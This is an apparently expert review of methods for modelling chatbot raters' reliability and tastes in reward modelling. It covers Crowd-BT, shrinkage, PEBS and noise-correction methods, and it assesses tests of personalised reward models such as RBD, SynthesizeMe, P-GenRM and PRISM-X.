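| Rater | Picks the long answer | η | γ | Reverses their choice when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long answers | 90% | 1 | 1 | 18% |
| Has no preference | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Likes short answers | 10% | 0 | 0 | 18% |

A rater who likes short answers is as consistent as one who likes long answers. If most raters like long answers, Crowd-BT reverses the first rater's choices, while the model with γ gives that rater the same value as someone who answers at random. Crowd-BT can also treat a consistent rater as random. If a rater shares the majority's taste in tone but not in length, and half the questions depend on each, their η will be near 0.5 and the model will give their choices almost no weight. Repeating some questions would distinguish consistent raters from random ones, but neither model requires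 repeats.

Reversing the sign of every score difference and replacing each η with 1 − η leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so the likelihood alone doesn't favour the majority. The penalty that Chen and colleagues add to keep the scores finite doesn't break this tie, but the starting point they recommend does. Assuming that most raters are good, they set every η to 1 and fit the scores first, so the first ranking follows the majority. If the two camps were the same size, a few chance answers would determine which half of the population the model treated as wrong.

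One remedy is to measure reliability only on questions where tastes hardly matter. Liu and colleagues quote a PRISM comparison in which the prompt asks for the president of South Africa. One chatbot names Jacob Zuma and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, who held the office when PRISM was collected. A rater who prefers the Zuma answer has probably made a mistake, whatever length or tone they like. When no expert is available to supply correct answers, Chen and colleagues suggest using pairs that more than ten raters have judged and on which at least 90% agree. A careful rater with unusual tastes in length could do well on these pairs, but the method would still lower the scores of the few who sincerely disagree with the majority.

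*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents a more recent model that explicitly includes rater quality. Its examples of human ranking studies include an image-compression challenge and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers. Most people may agree on which compressed image looks closer to the original, but a Chatbot Arena voter with a low estimated quality might be careless or might want something different from a chatbot.

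### Weak taste or much error

It might seem that a model could avoid this problem by giving each rater both a taste and a consistency factor. Let w_u be the rater's weights on features such as length, and d the difference in those features between two responses. The probability of choosing the first is then

σ( γ_u w_u · d ).

A rater's weight on a feature and their γ appear only as a product. A rater with a weight of 2 on length and a γ of 0.5 therefore has the same choice probabilities as one with a weight of 0.5 and a γ of 2, even though the first cares a lot about length but answers erratically, while the second cares little but answers carefully. If a rater's probability of choosing the longer answer rises only slowly as the gap in length grows, either description could fit.

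Asking the same question again doesn't solve this. Repeats give a better estimate of the probability that a person picks the long answer, but that probability depends only on the product.

Some differences between raters can't come from consistency alone, though. Suppose three raters have estimated products of (2, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 2) for length and formality. The first two might have the same taste, with the second rater twice as consistent. The third must weigh the two qualities differently, because no positive factor turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). A positive factor also can't turn a liking for length into a dislike. The signs and ratios of a rater's weights are therefore evidence of taste, provided there are enough answers to estimate them well, but their overall size could reflect either taste or consistency.

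The size of a person's rewards affects any average across people, but it matters much less to a system that serves only that person, because multiplying all their rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which response comes first.

### The debate among choice modellers

Economists who study how people choose between products or travel routes have argued about the same problem. They call a person's consistency their scale. From the late 1990s, the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere and others suggested that much of what looked like varied taste was really varied scale. In 2010, Denzil Fiebig and colleagues put into practice a model meant to separate the two, the generalised multinomial logit. In its simpler version, person n's coefficient on attribute k is

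θ_nk = α_n ( μ_k + s_k z_nk ),

where α_n is the person's scale, μ_k is the average taste, s_k is the spread of tastes and z_nk is a standard normal draw for that person and attribute. A large spread in α was supposed to indicate that people differ in scale.

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), Hess and Rose argued that attempts to separate differences in scale from differences in tastes were misguided. Choices identify only the distribution of θ, the product of scale and tastes, and a model that lets the coefficients vary together can already represent differences in scale. It predicts exactly the same choices as a model with a separate scale term if both have the same distribution of θ. For example, the product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal, so when scale and tastes are both lognormal, the data don't show how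 much of the variance comes from each. A model with a separate scale term may fit better than a simpler model, but Hess and Rose attribute the gain to a more flexible distribution.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, use appliance choices to illustrate why differences in scale are hard to separate from other sources of correlation. Some people respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing, which makes the two coefficients positively correlated. Others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. Differences in scale raise it, because a consistent chooser has larger coefficients on everything. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, the data can't show how much each of the three contributed. With ten coefficients there are 45 correlations to estimate, but the usual form of the generalised model replaces them with one scale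 parameter, which captures as much of the correlation as a single parameter can, whatever its source.

A researcher can still test whether the correlations follow the pattern that scale alone would produce. Hess and Train note that passing this test is only weak evidence that scale is the sole source, because there may be too little data to reveal others. Measurements from outside the choices are more promising. Hess and Rose accept that it should be possible to separate scale from taste when another part of the model also informs the estimate of scale. For raters of chatbots, attention checks or factual questions could provide this information, if people who are careless on those are equally careless on matters of taste.

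### The shrinkage weight

A developer who estimates each rater's reliability or taste also has to decide how far to trust estimates based on few answers. Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the population mean, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly.

Let θ be a rater's true parameter. Across raters it has mean m and variance τ². (This τ² is the variance of whatever parameter the model uses, and differs from the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of average answers coded as ±1.) The rater's own data give an estimate with a sampling error e, whose mean is zero and whose variance is V. Combine the two with a weight ω:

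shrunk estimate = ω (θ + e) + (1 − ω) m.

This misses the true value by ωe − (1 − ω)(θ − m). If the sampling error is unrelated to θ, the average squared miss is

ω² V + (1 − ω)² τ².

Its slope with respect to ω is 2ωV − 2(1 − ω)τ², which is zero when

ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

The weight on a rater's own estimate, τ²/(τ² + V), is the share of the variance in raw estimates that comes from real differences between raters. For binary answers near 50%, the sampling variance V is about 0.25/n after n answers. If the parameter is the probability of picking the long answer and τ² is 0.04, then V is 0.0625 after four answers and the weight is 0.04/0.1025, or 0.39. After 50 answers, V is 0.005 and the weight is 0.89. The rater's own answers and the population mean count equally after about six answers. With a population mean of 50%, a rater who picks the long answer three times out of four gets a shrunk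 estimate of 60%, while one who picks it 38 times out of 50 gets 73%.

In practice, τ² must also be estimated from the data. A common estimate is the variance of the raw estimates minus their average sampling variance, or zero if the result is negative. If every rater answers four times by tossing a fair coin, their raw rates have a variance of 0.0625, all of it from sampling error, so the estimate of τ² is around zero. Each rater's estimate then shrinks to roughly the population mean, which is correct because the answers don't reflect taste. As with the covariance between repeated answers, the subtraction assumes that a rater's errors are independent, and anything stable about the rater remains in τ².

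Shrinkage lowers the average error over all raters but can raise it for individuals. A person with truly extreme tastes who has given only four answers will get an estimate much too close to the mean.

### PEBS and the use of rating scales

When people give scores instead of making comparisons, they also differ in how they use the scale. One person gives most responses between 70 and 90, and another uses everything from 5 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, models this with a slope and an offset:

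score by rater j = α_j r(x, y) + β_j + error.

The reward r comes from a model trained on all raters' preferences together and stays fixed. The offset β measures how generous the rater is in general, and the slope α is how many points their score rises for each extra unit of reward. PEBS fits a straight line to each rater's scores, then shrinks the slope and the offset separately towards the population's values.

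The main test used 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six scores each. Raj held out a fifth of each rater's scores at a time and measured the root-mean-square error of the predictions in slider points.

| Calibration | Error in points | Change from shared calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One slope and offset shared by all | 25.52 | – |
| Separate for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
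| Separate for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting each rater separately, and shrinkage adds a further 0.4 points. Shrinkage helps more clearly when data are scarce. Shrunk fits do worse than the shared calibration with three scores per rater but beat it with five or more, while unshrunk fits only match it at 20. With Raj's variance estimates, the weight on a rater's own offset would be about 0.56 for six scores and 0.97 for 144, the most that any rater gave. PEBS predicts less accurately than the shared calibration for 28.1% of raters.

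The accuracy of predicted comparisons did not improve at all. It was 68.34% with the shared calibration and 68.34% with PEBS. If α is positive and r(A) is greater than r(B), then

α r(A) + β > α r(B) + β,

because the offset appears on both sides and multiplying by a positive number preserves the order. Every rater's ranking is therefore the pooled model's ranking. Only a negative slope could change it, by turning the whole ranking upside down. One rater of the 1,394 had a slope slightly below zero after shrinkage, too few to affect the result. PEBS can learn that one person gives higher scores than another, but it can't represent one person who likes long answers and another who likes short ones.

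Most of the 8.58% reduction in error reflects how high people set the slider in general. On the real rewards, adjusting offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting slopes alone by 0.74%. Raj reports that the gain from shrinking offsets still appears when the rewards are permuted, which removes any information about the quality of the responses. Someone whose average score is 80 will probably give another high score, whatever the response, so only the slope adjustment needs a meaningful reward.

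Some of a rater's generosity may not be a lasting habit. Scores within one conversation share a topic and a mood, so they help predict one another. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of single scores, the improvement fell to 5.88%. Training on earlier scores and testing on later ones gave an improvement of 7.55%, which suggests that much of a rater's generosity persists over the period PRISM covers.

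Slopes are harder to interpret. Raj attributes the variation in slopes on PRISM mainly to differences in raters' values, because this variation far exceeds the noise in their ratings. But a rater may have a low slope because they use a narrow part of the slider or because they see little difference between responses, so the scale confound reappears in ratings. A rater with a low slope may also have strong tastes that the pooled reward doesn't capture. If someone cares only about humour and the pooled reward is unrelated to humour, their slope will be near zero however carefully they answer.

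The breakdown into offsets and slopes may also be specific to PRISM. On PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts and responses were, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, yet adjusting only offsets or only slopes made the predictions worse. On MultiPref's five-level comparisons, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%, although a formula based on normally distributed differences between raters had predicted 17.96%.

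Calibration can still matter for training, because several training methods use the size of a reward difference as well as its sign. Raj found that a measure of how well the model's probabilities fit held-out pairs improved by 5.7% on average, though the typical pair hardly changed and a minority of raters accounted for most of the gain. Raj links the gain to raters with unusual offsets, but subtracting one of a rater's scores from the other cancels the offset, so differences in raters' slopes are the more likely source.

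### Error that depends on the comparison

The amount of error depends on the question as well as the rater. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for one reason, since it predicts more reversals when two responses have similar rewards. A comparison can also be hard when one response is much better, for example when a rater without mathematical training has to choose between two long proofs.

Ignoring how hard each pair is can make a careful rater look unreliable. Suppose everyone picks the better response on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. A rater whose pairs are 80% easy will be right 88% of the time, and one whose pairs are 80% hard will be right 67% of the time. A model that doesn't distinguish easy pairs from hard ones will give the second rater a lower reliability. This could happen with PRISM, because some participants asked harder questions than others.

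If each pair has its own difficulty h and the preference probability is σ(Δ/h), where Δ is the reward difference, then comparisons of a single pair determine only the ratio Δ/h. A large difference that is hard to see looks the same as a small one that is easy to see. Comparing several overlapping pairs gives more information, because the reward differences have to add up, but differences between people can then be mistaken for difficulty.

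Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment with snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If everyone shared one set of utilities and all pairs were equally easy, the last figure would have to be above 84%, and the Bradley–Terry model would put it at 88%. One explanation is that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. Another is that people have different tastes and make no errors at all:

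| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

These shares reproduce all three percentages exactly. Other patterns do rule out one of the explanations. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. If each person had a fixed ranking, at most 10% would put B above A and at most 10% would put C above B, so at least 80% would put A above C. Si proves that differences in taste can't produce this pattern even if individuals choose with some randomness, as long as their errors depend only on differences in utility, so the comparison of A with C must be especially hard. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, rules out difficulty as the only explanation,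 but three equal groups with different rankings can produce it.

Si tested both explanations on the snack data and on an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. Differences between people fitted the pooled choices better than varying difficulty in both cases. This is a reason to be wary of inferring difficulty from pooled data, but it doesn't prove that taste caused the pattern, since a population can contain both.

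Reward-model researchers have mostly treated disagreement on hard examples as noise to remove. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, let the probability of a wrong label vary from example to example. They first ran an automatic tool on five public datasets to find suspect labels. It flagged 1.44% of examples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain such a wide range, and the tool can't distinguish a slip from a sincere minority opinion.

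SelectiveRM matches the reward model's predictions with the labels of similar texts, but only for a chosen fraction of the data. It leaves out the examples that are hardest to match, whose labels contradict the consensus among similar texts. If 70% of users like long answers and 30% dislike them, and the developer keeps 70% of the data, the method could get the closest match by discarding every dislike. This would improve the model if the task had right answers, but otherwise it would erase the minority's taste.

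CleanRM, from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, works with feedback on single responses, such as likes. Each response has two error rates: e₁, the chance that a true like appears as a dislike, and e₀, the chance of the reverse. The share of likes that a developer observes is

observed share = (1 − e₁ − e₀) × true share + e₀.

The observed share of likes depends on three unknowns, the true share and the two error rates. If 60% of users are recorded as liking a response, the true share could be 60% with no errors, or 100% with 40% of likes recorded as dislikes (e₁ = 0.4). Pan and colleagues accept that noisy feedback alone generally can't distinguish between such cases, so they add a small set of clean labels from experts or repeated annotation. They train a network to estimate the error rates so that the corrected feedback resembles the clean labels on similar texts.

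The result depends on whose judgement counts as clean. In one of the paper's examples, practical help and an empathetic reply are both appropriate responses to a user. The paper takes the practical reply as the true preference and treats the choices made by people who value emotional support as noise. Suppose that 60% of users like the practical reply, and the clean labels lead the method to set e₁ to 0.4 and e₀ to zero. The correction replaces each like with 1/0.6, or 1.67, and each dislike with zero. The average is then exactly 1, as if every user had liked the practical reply.

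## Tests of whether person terms predict real raters' choices

Reliability models can misclassify taste as error, and models with a flexible person term can misclassify error as taste. The usual evidence for a person term is that a model with one predicts held-out choices better than a pooled reward model does. That improvement may also come from a better shared reward function, more parameters or more careful tuning, none of which depends on who the rater is.

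### Six checks

| Check | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the person term | Predict every rater's choices with the shared part alone | The gain comes from a better shared reward function |
| Exchange it | Predict a rater's choices with another rater's person term | Any rater's term would help as much |
| Shuffle identities | Assign choices to raters at random and refit the model | The gain comes from extra flexibility |
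| Plant a signal | Add a known taste to the data and refit | The method would miss taste even if it were there |
| Vary the data per rater | Refit with fewer comparisons, or test only raters with many | Raters supplied too few comparisons |
| Hold out whole conversations | Test on conversations that contributed nothing to training | The gain comes from a topic or mood that one conversation's choices share |

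Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer long answers, 20 prefer short ones, and each follows their taste 90% of the time. A model with the right person term for each rater predicts 90% of held-out choices. Without person terms, it always predicts the long answer and is right 74% of the time. With a randomly chosen other rater's term, it is right 64% of the time, because that rater may have the opposite taste. Swapping the terms therefore lowers accuracy by 26 points, although the right terms add only 16 points over having none. If all the raters chose at random, all three versions would score 50%.

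Removing the person term from a trained model requires no retraining, but it can make the term look more useful than it is. Because the shared and personal parts are trained together, the personal parts may capture some patterns that the shared part would otherwise capture. The shared part alone can then predict worse than a pooled model trained without person terms. A fair test also compares the full model with a pooled model trained on the same data and tuned as carefully.

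Shuffling is most informative when whole conversations move between raters. Shuffling single choices separates choices from the same conversation as well as choices by the same rater, so a gain that disappears could have depended on either grouping. The swap test for variational encoders reverses a rater's own choices, and the test of PEBS permutes rewards. Neither exchanges one rater for another, so neither can replace shuffling between raters.

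### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues ran most of these checks on their own model, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). It is a low-rank model that splits each rater's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u, so that r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

As in LoRe, e(x, y) is a fixed embedding of 4,096 numbers and the columns of V are the shared reward functions. All raters share the population weights w̄, and δ_u is rater u's deviation from them. Setting every δ_u to zero gives a pooled reward model.

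Training minimises the average prediction loss plus the penalty

λ_pop |Vw̄|² + λ_δ · average of |Vδ_u|² over raters.

The two strengths, λ_pop and λ_δ, let the developer restrain the personal part without restraining the shared part. Tuning on validation data gave a λ_pop of 0.01 and a λ_δ of 10, the largest value on the grid, but accuracy barely differed between settings.

The Community Alignment experiments used English comparisons from 200 raters, sampled from those with at least 50 pairs. The median rater had 225 pairs, probably from about 75 separate choices, since picking the best of four responses yields three pairs. For PRISM, the researchers kept 1,029 raters, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each.

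On Community Alignment, RBD predicted held-out choices 3.0 points better than the pretrained reward model, while LoRe, which had memorised its training pairs, did 3.2 points worse. The removal check shows that RBD's advantage came entirely from the shared part rather than from personalisation. Setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by −0.0007, or about six of the 9,010 held-out pairs, with a variation between runs of ±0.0019. The exchange also showed no benefit from personalisation, since the advantage of a rater's own reward function over another rater's was about 0.00 on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

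One possible reason is that the penalty suppressed the deviations. Eldagla and colleagues tried nine values of the penalty weight λ_δ, from 0 to 16, and found no gain at any of them. With no penalty, the deviations contributed −0.12 ± 0.24 points. Scarce data is another possible reason, but there was also no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

Their test on 60 new raters, with the shared part learned from 140 others, showed no gain either. The population weights alone predicted 66.6% of these raters' held-out choices, compared with 63.8% for the pretrained model.

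| Pairs from each new rater | Accuracy with a fitted deviation | Change from population weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

With few pairs, the deviation probably fitted error. This test is less decisive than the others, though, because a new rater's deviation can only combine the columns of V. If the penalty kept the first 140 raters' deviations close to zero, training would have done little to fit those columns to differences between people, and they may have been poorly suited to representing anyone's taste.

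The shared part is also why a personalised model needs to be compared with a pooled model trained on the same data. In a separate run, the population weights fitted to Community Alignment correctly predicted 70.5% of its held-out pairs, while the pretrained model predicted 63.6% and weights fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8%. Much of what a model learns from such a dataset seems specific to its prompts, responses and instructions, and any model trained on the dataset can benefit from this, with or without a person term.

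### Planting a taste

No gain on real data could mean that the raters had no lasting tastes, or that RBD failed to find them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore first tested RBD on 60 simulated raters, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. All the raters judged responses from the same pool of 1,200, written by a language model. If each rater had received custom-written responses, a single reward function could have succeeded by recognising which rater a response was meant for. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs.

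| Reward function | Accuracy on simulated raters |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 48.0% |
| One function fitted to all raters | 52.2% |
| Each rater's own fitted function | 91.1% |
| Each rater's true function | 100% |

Over four runs, a rater's own function beat another rater's by 40 percentage points. RBD can therefore find personal tastes of this kind, but it was less successful at identifying individual raters. In a related test that varied how much the raters' tastes differed, about half of the fitted functions resembled a different rater's true function more than the rater's own.

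The second test used PRISM's real responses. For each pair, the researchers took the difference between the two embeddings, removed its component along a chosen direction, and added an artificial preference along that direction. One group of raters liked the direction and another disliked it. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy was 54% without the added preference and 83% with it. A rater's own function scored 88%, and a single function for everyone scored 57%, so 15 pairs were enough to recover this taste.

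But the added taste was very strong. Its size was half the median length of the difference between two responses' embeddings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has a component of only about 1/64 of its length along any chosen axis. By that rough standard, the added taste was 32 times as large as what one direction would ordinarily contribute. The only other strength the researchers report was eight times larger. The test shows that PRISM has enough data to reveal a strong, consistent taste, but it doesn't show how weak a taste RBD can detect.

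### Tastes that the test could miss

Eldagla and colleagues note that their results don't rule out weaker tastes or tastes that are encoded differently. All their experiments used one frozen embedding. The model that produced it was trained to predict preferences in general, so it may have kept little information about features that divide people. RBD's rewards are also linear in the embedding. A rater who wants medium-length answers has a stable taste, but RBD can't represent it unless some linear combination of the embedding's 4,096 numbers peaks at medium length.

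In a larger sample from Community Alignment, the response with more words won only 50.8% of held-out pairs. Raters might not care about length, or this average might hide consistent preferences for longer answers in some raters and shorter ones in others. A simple way to find out, without fitting a reward model, would be to count how often each rater picks the longer response in each half of their data and see whether the differences between raters persist.

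These experiments left out the two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons that are not in English, so differences between countries may be smaller in the sample than in the full dataset.

The size of the test also limits how small an effect it could detect. If the predictions with and without the deviations disagreed on 10% of the 9,010 pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.33 points, or somewhat larger because pairs from the same choice are related. The test would probably have detected a gain of one point but not a fifth of a point.

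The researchers held out individual conversation turns rather than whole conversations, so some test choices may come from the same conversations as training choices. This overlap would tend to help a person term that had learned a passing mood or topic. RBD's person terms still didn't help, so the overlap is not a reason to doubt the null result.

### SynthesizeMe

Other researchers report gains from personalisation on real raters. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes a method that uses text as its person term. A language model generates possible explanations for some of a rater's earlier choices, and the method keeps those that best predict other choices by the same rater. The method then produces a short description of the rater, called a persona, and selects informative examples of their choices. The persona and examples go into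 the prompt of a language model that judges new responses, or into the input of a fine-tuned reward model.

The researchers also built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They kept raters with at least five pairs, used GPT-4o-mini to select questions on which reasonable people might disagree, and dropped pairs on which five language-model judges all agreed. This left 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 voters and about 720 PRISM participants. The last filter removes obvious choices, but it probably also increases the share of rater errors among the remaining choices. The judges may disagree on a pair because its two responses are nearly equal in quality, and a person would also choose inconsistently between them.

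The benchmark orders each test rater's conversations by time and tests on the final 30%, using the earlier ones to inform the person term. This split holds out whole conversations and also requires a rater's taste to persist from earlier conversations to later ones.

The table shows results with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It includes three earlier methods that the researchers reran. VPL is a variational encoder, GPO uses a small network to predict a rater's choices from their earlier ones, and PAL gives each rater weights on a few prototype preferences.

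| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, nothing about the rater | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe's persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same type of reward model, with personas | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| The same, with personas and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

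SynthesizeMe clearly helped the judge, but every personalised method without a fine-tuned SynthesizeMe reward model did worse than the pooled model. For GPO, VPL and PAL, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the person term. The pooled model didn't need a history for each rater, so it was trained on the unfiltered datasets, which are much larger. Training VPL with and without its latent code on the same examples would be a cleaner comparison.

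The comparison of fine-tuned reward models with and without SynthesizeMe is closer to a removal check. Across three model sizes, two datasets and two versions of the prompt, adding SynthesizeMe changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points. The researchers note that the improvements lie within their confidence intervals. The reported percentages for Chatbot Arena, where the largest improvement occurred, match fractions of 284 test pairs, so that improvement would be a difference of only four pairs.

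The judge may have improved because the examples of a voter's choices contained information about what Chatbot Arena voters usually prefer, rather than about that voter's own tastes. A language model that has never trained on Chatbot Arena may lack this general information, so another voter's examples might have helped just as much. Testing the judge with a persona and examples from a randomly chosen rater would separate the two effects.

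The researchers did swap personas between raters in a different test. PRISM's participants had written down what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched one of these statements. Personas written by the largest model matched their own rater's statement 56% of the time and a random rater's about 46% to 47% of the time. This gap is evidence that personas contain something specific to their rater. But most of the matches would also have occurred with a random rater's statement, perhaps because many people ask for clear and accurate answers. The test also compared personas with what people say they want, which may not predict their choices.

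On Chatbot Arena, each extra example from a rater raised the judge's accuracy by about 0.8 points. Extra examples did not help on PRISM, and the researchers suggest this is because a participant's extra choices often concern the same few topics. The Chatbot Arena result is ambiguous because only raters with enough examples could be included at each point on the curve. The group of raters therefore changed as the number of examples grew, and prolific voters may be easier to predict. Testing one fixed group of voters with different numbers of examples would remove this ambiguity.

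### P-GenRM

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report larger gains on the same benchmark. Their reward model is a language model that reads some of a rater's earlier choices, writes a persona suited to the current question, lists weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. They first trained it on examples of such reasoning written by OpenAI's o3 model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions and criteria that matched what raters said they wanted. A final training stage focused on hard cases.

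At test time, P-GenRM can write several such evaluations and average their scores. It can also add evaluations based on the histories of similar raters. These results again come from a model with eight billion parameters.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 evaluations from the rater's own history | 73.6% | 65.8% |
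| 8 evaluations from similar raters' histories | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| 32 evaluations from the rater's own history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the rater's own history, 8 from similar raters' | 75.9% | 68.1% |

With one evaluation, P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena (about 2 standard errors) and 2.1 points on PRISM (about 2.5 standard errors). A version with 70 billion parameters gained 2.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.8 on PRISM.

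How much of this gain comes from taste is unclear. P-GenRM writes out its reasoning, learned from a stronger model's examples and received extra training on hard cases, while the pooled model did none of this. The ablations published with the main results remove stages of training but keep the rater's history. A suitable pooled baseline would be the same reasoning model, trained the same way without any history. Averaging is another advantage unrelated to taste. Averaging 32 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy by 2.9 and 2.3 points, although the model received no further information about the rater.

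Replacing a rater's own history with similar raters' histories is close to an exchange check. With eight evaluations in each case, the replacement lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 8.1 on PRISM. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence that a model can use information specific to the rater, especially since the replacements were chosen for their similarity.

Even so, a person's history reflects the topics they write about as well as their taste, and P-GenRM can also draw on earlier turns of an ongoing dialogue. A persona based on someone else's conversations about cooking could suggest irrelevant criteria for a question about religion, even if both people had the same tastes. Exchanging only the recorded choices, or matching histories by topic, would test this. On PRISM, accuracy with similar raters' histories was 5.6 points below the pooled model's. Opposite tastes could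 cause such a drop, as in the example of the 100 raters, but so could irrelevant criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the information about the rater and kept the model the same. On 15% of PRISM, o3 predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the rater, 63.3% with demographic information, 64.0% with a persona that o3 inferred, and 64.2% with the participant's written instructions. Combining the persona, the instructions and the participant's ratings of qualities such as factuality gave 66.2%. This is a useful test of removing rater information, but a test that swaps in another rater's information is still needed. Their example of written instructions asks for truthful and respectful answers, which could improve predictions for almost any rater.

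| Check | RBD | SynthesizeMe | P-GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the person term | No loss | Reward models 2.5 points worse to 1.4 better with it | Different kind of pooled model; small test with o3 |
| Exchange it | No loss on real raters | Only against written wishes | Loss of 6.7 to 8.1 points |
| Shuffle identities | – | – | – |
| Plant a signal | Recovered strong tastes | – | – |
| Vary the data per rater | No gain even with at least 200 pairs | Judge improved on Chatbot Arena, not on PRISM | Varied the amount of history |
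| Hold out whole conversations | Whole turns only | Tested on later conversations | Used SynthesizeMe's benchmark |

A dash means that the work reports no such check. RBD's closest equivalent to shuffling identities was to flip each pair's label at random and refit, which reduced accuracy to chance. This result shows that the shared reward function reflects real choices, but random flipping removes shared preferences from the data along with individual ones.

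The findings for RBD and P-GenRM are compatible. P-GenRM can use a rater's earlier conversations and adapt its criteria to the question, while RBD can represent a rater's taste only as one fixed direction in an embedding. P-GenRM might therefore capture tastes that RBD can't, but P-GenRM's tests don't yet separate those tastes from the other information in a rater's history.

### Personal criteria without personal choices

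The similarly named *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes its preferences from a very different source. Its questions come from LaMP-QA, a personalised question-answering dataset that lists the points an answer to each user's question should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy those points and another to avoid them, and the benchmark treats the first as the user's choice. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs, with one question per user.

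Five annotators scored the responses from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the preferred responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 across the three subject areas and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The rejected responses also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on general helpfulness. The annotators judged whether a response met the listed criteria, but the users themselves never chose between the two responses. The data therefore include none of the users' inconsistency and no direct evidence of what they would have picked.

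Reward models did fairly well without any information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76% this way, and between 98% and 99% when it also received the user's criteria. Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores without user information to overlap between personal criteria and general ideas of a good answer. In their example, one criterion for a workplace question is communication with the supervisor. Many people with that problem would want the same advice, so the criterion may describe what the question calls for more than the user's lasting taste.

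The benchmark also has no earlier choices by the user, only a profile built from past questions and accompanying text. Adding this profile to fine-tuned reward models improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject with an eight-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with a three-billion-parameter one. Ordinary reward models did worse with the raw profile in their prompts, but much of that loss was recovered when a separate model converted the profile into predicted criteria. The benchmark tests whether a model can infer unstated needs from someone's history. It can't show whether a person term fitted to choices has captured taste or error, because it includes no such choices.

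### PRISM participants two years later

For *PRISM-X*, 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, returned two years later. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first had been trained with standard DPO on all PRISM participants' choices. The second, a personalised version, was trained on the same choices and also learned a ten-token embedding for each participant, which was placed before the prompt. The third had no additional training. The fourth used a written prompt containing the participant's demographic details or a summary of their earlier choices.

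| Model | Favourite first response | Rating compared with the model without additional training |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| No additional training | 22.0% | – |
| Personalised prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Most of the improvement came from pooled training. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the personalised version only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in first choices was borderline significant, and the gap in rankings after a full conversation was not significant. In a direct comparison, participants would choose the personalised version over the pooled one about 53% of the time, under the logistic model that the researchers fitted to first choices.

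Both trained models wrote longer answers, and the researchers' automated graders scored those answers higher for flattery and for seeking a relationship with the user. On average, participants preferred all three traits. This helps explain why pooled training did so well, since it could amplify popular traits without learning anything about individuals. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage over the untrained model more than it reduced the personalised model's advantage, which remained significant.

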